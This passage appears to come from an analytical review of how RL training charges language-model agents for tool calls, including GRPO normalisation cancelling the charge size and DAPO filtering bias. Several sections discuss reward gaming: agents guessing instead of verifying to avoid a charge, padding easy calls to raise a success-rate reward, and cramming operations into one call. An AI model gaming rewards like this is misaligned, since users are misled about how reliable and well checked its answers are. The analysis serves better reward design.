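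The remedy allows one more round of tool use than the number of required tools and subtracts 0.5 from the reward if a run exceeds that limit. Under the paper's formula, the penalty stays at 0.5 however many extra rounds the run takes. Two other penalties discourage rotating an image that needs no tools and getting the right answer after looking at the wrong part of an image. Removing all three penalties lowered accuracy from 83.7% to 71.2% on a test of fine visual detail and from 60.1% to 55.9% on one that requires several tools. It is unknown how much of the drop came from removing the penalty for extra rounds.

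### When the size of the charge cancels out

Most of these experiments train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model attempts a question several times, and the update compares each attempt with the rest of its group. An attempt with reward r gets the advantage

A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Subtracting the mean removes any charge that all attempts share, which is harmless. Dividing by the standard deviation has a stranger effect. Suppose every answer in the group is correct, so that attempt i, with nᵢ calls, has the reward 1 − cnᵢ. Then

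```
mean                 =  1 − c · (mean number of calls)

standard deviation   =  c · (standard deviation of the calls)

Aᵢ  =  − (nᵢ − mean number of calls) / (standard deviation of the calls)
```

The charge c has disappeared. Take four correct answers with 0, 1, 1 and 2 calls. Their advantages are about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, whether c is 0.05 or 0.0001. If c is exactly 0, all four advantages are 0. In such a group, a tiny charge therefore pushes as hard as a large one. (Implementations often add a very small constant to the denominator, which matters only if c is about as small.)

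This can teach an agent to skip calls that are worth making. Suppose an agent always succeeds with a call and succeeds 98% of the time without it. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the charge is 0.001, so the call raises the expected reward by 0.02 before the charge, which is 20 times the charge. Suppose also that half of the attempts in a group of 16 make the call.

- In 85% of groups, all 16 answers are correct. Each attempt with a call gets an advantage of −1, and each attempt without one gets +1.
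- In 14% of groups, one attempt without a call fails. The attempts with a call then get only about +0.26.
- In the remaining 1%, two or more fail, and the attempts with a call get about +0.4.

An attempt with a call has an average advantage of about −0.81, compared with +0.04 without the charge. Training therefore discourages the call, and keeps doing so as calls become rarer, until the agent has lost the 2 points of accuracy that the call provided. With this training rule, even a charge far too small to change which policy is best can move the agent away from that policy.

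Zeng and colleagues use a variant called DAPO. As their paper describes it, DAPO discards groups in which all answers are correct or all are wrong, so the exact cancellation can't occur. But this filter introduces the opposite error. In the groups that remain in our example, attempts without a call fail about 13% of the time instead of 2%, because the filter discards most of their successes. The call then looks worthwhile even at a charge of 0.05, which is more than its real gain.

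The filter also prevents questions that a model always answers correctly, where calls are most wasteful, from directly training it to make fewer calls. The large drop in calls on GSM8K must have come mainly from habits learned on harder problems.

Abdelaziz et al. and Guo et al. both use GRPO, so the cancellation applies whenever the attempts in a group differ only in the penalty for extra calls. Such groups are probably less common with their rewards, which have several other parts that vary between attempts. Before training, Guo et al. removed questions that were uniformly easy or hard, but a question can become easy during training.

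For EAPO the cancellation is only approximate, assuming that it normalises rewards as GRPO does. When all answers are correct and β is small, the reward falls almost linearly with each extra call, so normalisation nearly removes β, as it removes c. At β = 1 the reward curves enough for β to affect the normalised rewards. The approximate cancellation may partly explain why Chen and colleagues found their results robust over a broad range of β.

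To make the size of the charge matter, a designer could subtract the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation. In the example, the average difference between attempts with and without a call would then be 0.019, the true gain of 0.02 minus the charge.

### Fewer calls at the same cost

As with the counts discussed earlier, CodeVision's budget may not track the resource behind it, because it counts rounds of tool use, not operations. The model edits an image by writing a program. In a single round of one example, it brightened an image, raised the contrast, and cropped, rotated and sharpened it. Three of those five operations had never appeared in its reinforcement-learning data.

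Guo and colleagues present this as efficiency, which is accurate if the main concern is the delay of each round. If each operation had its own fee, the agent would have owed five fees, but the count rose by only one. The Python interpreter in the experiments by Zeng and colleagues allows the same substitution, since one long script can do the work of several short ones. Zeng and colleagues report the number of calls but not how much computation the scripts used.

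The agent may also replace calls with long written reasoning, which costs money too. Chen and colleagues checked for this and found that EAPO produced both fewer calls and less text than GRPO. Their saving is therefore more credible than if they had counted only calls.

A subtler risk is that the agent answers from memory when it should have checked. None of these papers documents a model doing this to avoid a charge, but their measurements would mostly miss it, because a maths benchmark gives a correct guess the same score as a verified answer. A user without an answer key would be reassured only by the verified answer.

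Models sometimes neglect tools even when calls carry no charge. Zeng and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 often made no call on problems they almost never solved without tools, apparently because they treated their wrong answers as correct. A charge can't correct this, because it adds an incentive not to call in cases where the model already calls too little.

### Questions to the user

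Training could charge an agent for asking the user a question, just as it can for a search, but none of the experiments described here does so. Abdelaziz and colleagues come closest, with training data that include 1,500 conversations that call for clarification because the software has hidden a tool the agent needs. Their budget counts only tool calls, so an agent that asks the user for an account number instead of looking it up uses one fewer call and is not charged for the user's time.

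Of the designs above, a charge only on correct answers suits questions poorly, because a question takes up the user's time whether or not the agent succeeds. Under the 0.05 rule, an agent that usually fails at a task could ask many questions with almost no expected penalty. A free allowance fits better, since many users would accept one question about an ambiguous request but resent a fourth.

Group-normalised training is especially likely to discourage questions that prevent rare mistakes. If an agent guesses a user's meaning correctly 98% of the time, the earlier calculation applies with a question in place of the call. Most groups contain no mistakes, so from them the agent learns only that asking lowers its reward. A reward of 0 or 1 also gives a misunderstanding about a font the same weight as one about which files to delete.

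### When tool use did not fall

Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *One Tool Is Enough*, looked for tool avoidance and didn't find it. Their agent, RepoNavigator, searches a large software project for the code that a bug report concerns. Its only tool jumps to where the project defines a given name. Half of the reward measures how well the agent's final list of locations matches the correct list, and the other half is the share of its tool calls that succeed.

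The number of successful calls rose during training while the total stayed level or increased, although the team had worried that the agent would make fewer calls to protect its success rate. The 7B model's total rose markedly, which the team attributes to more exploration by a model that was initially worse at using the tool.

This is weak evidence about charges, because a success rate includes no charge for calls. An agent with 9 successes in 10 calls has the same rate as one with 90 in 100. If anything, the reward favours unnecessary calls. If one of an agent's first two calls fails, its rate is 50%, and eight easy calls would raise that to 90% and add 0.2 to its reward. Some of the 7B model's extra calls might therefore have raised its success rate without helping the search, though the paper also shows that allowing more calls generally improved the results.

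The task also gives the agent a reason to keep using the tool. The project is too large for the model to read at once, so an agent that avoids the tool has little chance of finding the right code. A modest charge would therefore probably leave many of its calls in place. In the maths experiments, by contrast, the models can often do without the tool.

### What a call would have to cost

None of these papers bases its charge on a measurement of the money or time a call takes. When a paper reports both accuracy and the number of calls, we can still estimate the break-even price of a call. At 7B, Zeng and colleagues' model trained with a charge made 3.4 fewer calls per question and lost 1.1 points of accuracy, or about 0.3 points per call saved. A designer should prefer that model if a call costs more than about 0.3% of the value of a correct answer, which is 0.6 cents if a correct answer is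 worth $2, as in the earlier example. On AIME 2024 alone, the break-even price is about 1.9%, or 4 cents.

These figures compare only two models, so they are not enough to determine the best charge. A smaller charge might have saved nearly as many calls and lost less accuracy. Zeng and colleagues report results only for a charge of 0.05, and Guo and colleagues only switch their penalties on or off. Abdelaziz and colleagues vary the budget but not the strength of the penalty. Chen and colleagues do vary the strength, but their β is not a fixed charge per call, because the same β penalizes the agent more on easy questions than on hard ones.

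A more useful experiment would train the same model at several charges, from zero to well above the estimated price of a call, and repeat each run. It would report accuracy, number of calls and total cost separately for easy and hard questions. A designer who knows the price of a call could then find the charge that gives the highest net gain and check whether it is close to that price. There is little reason to assume that it would be with group-normalised training.
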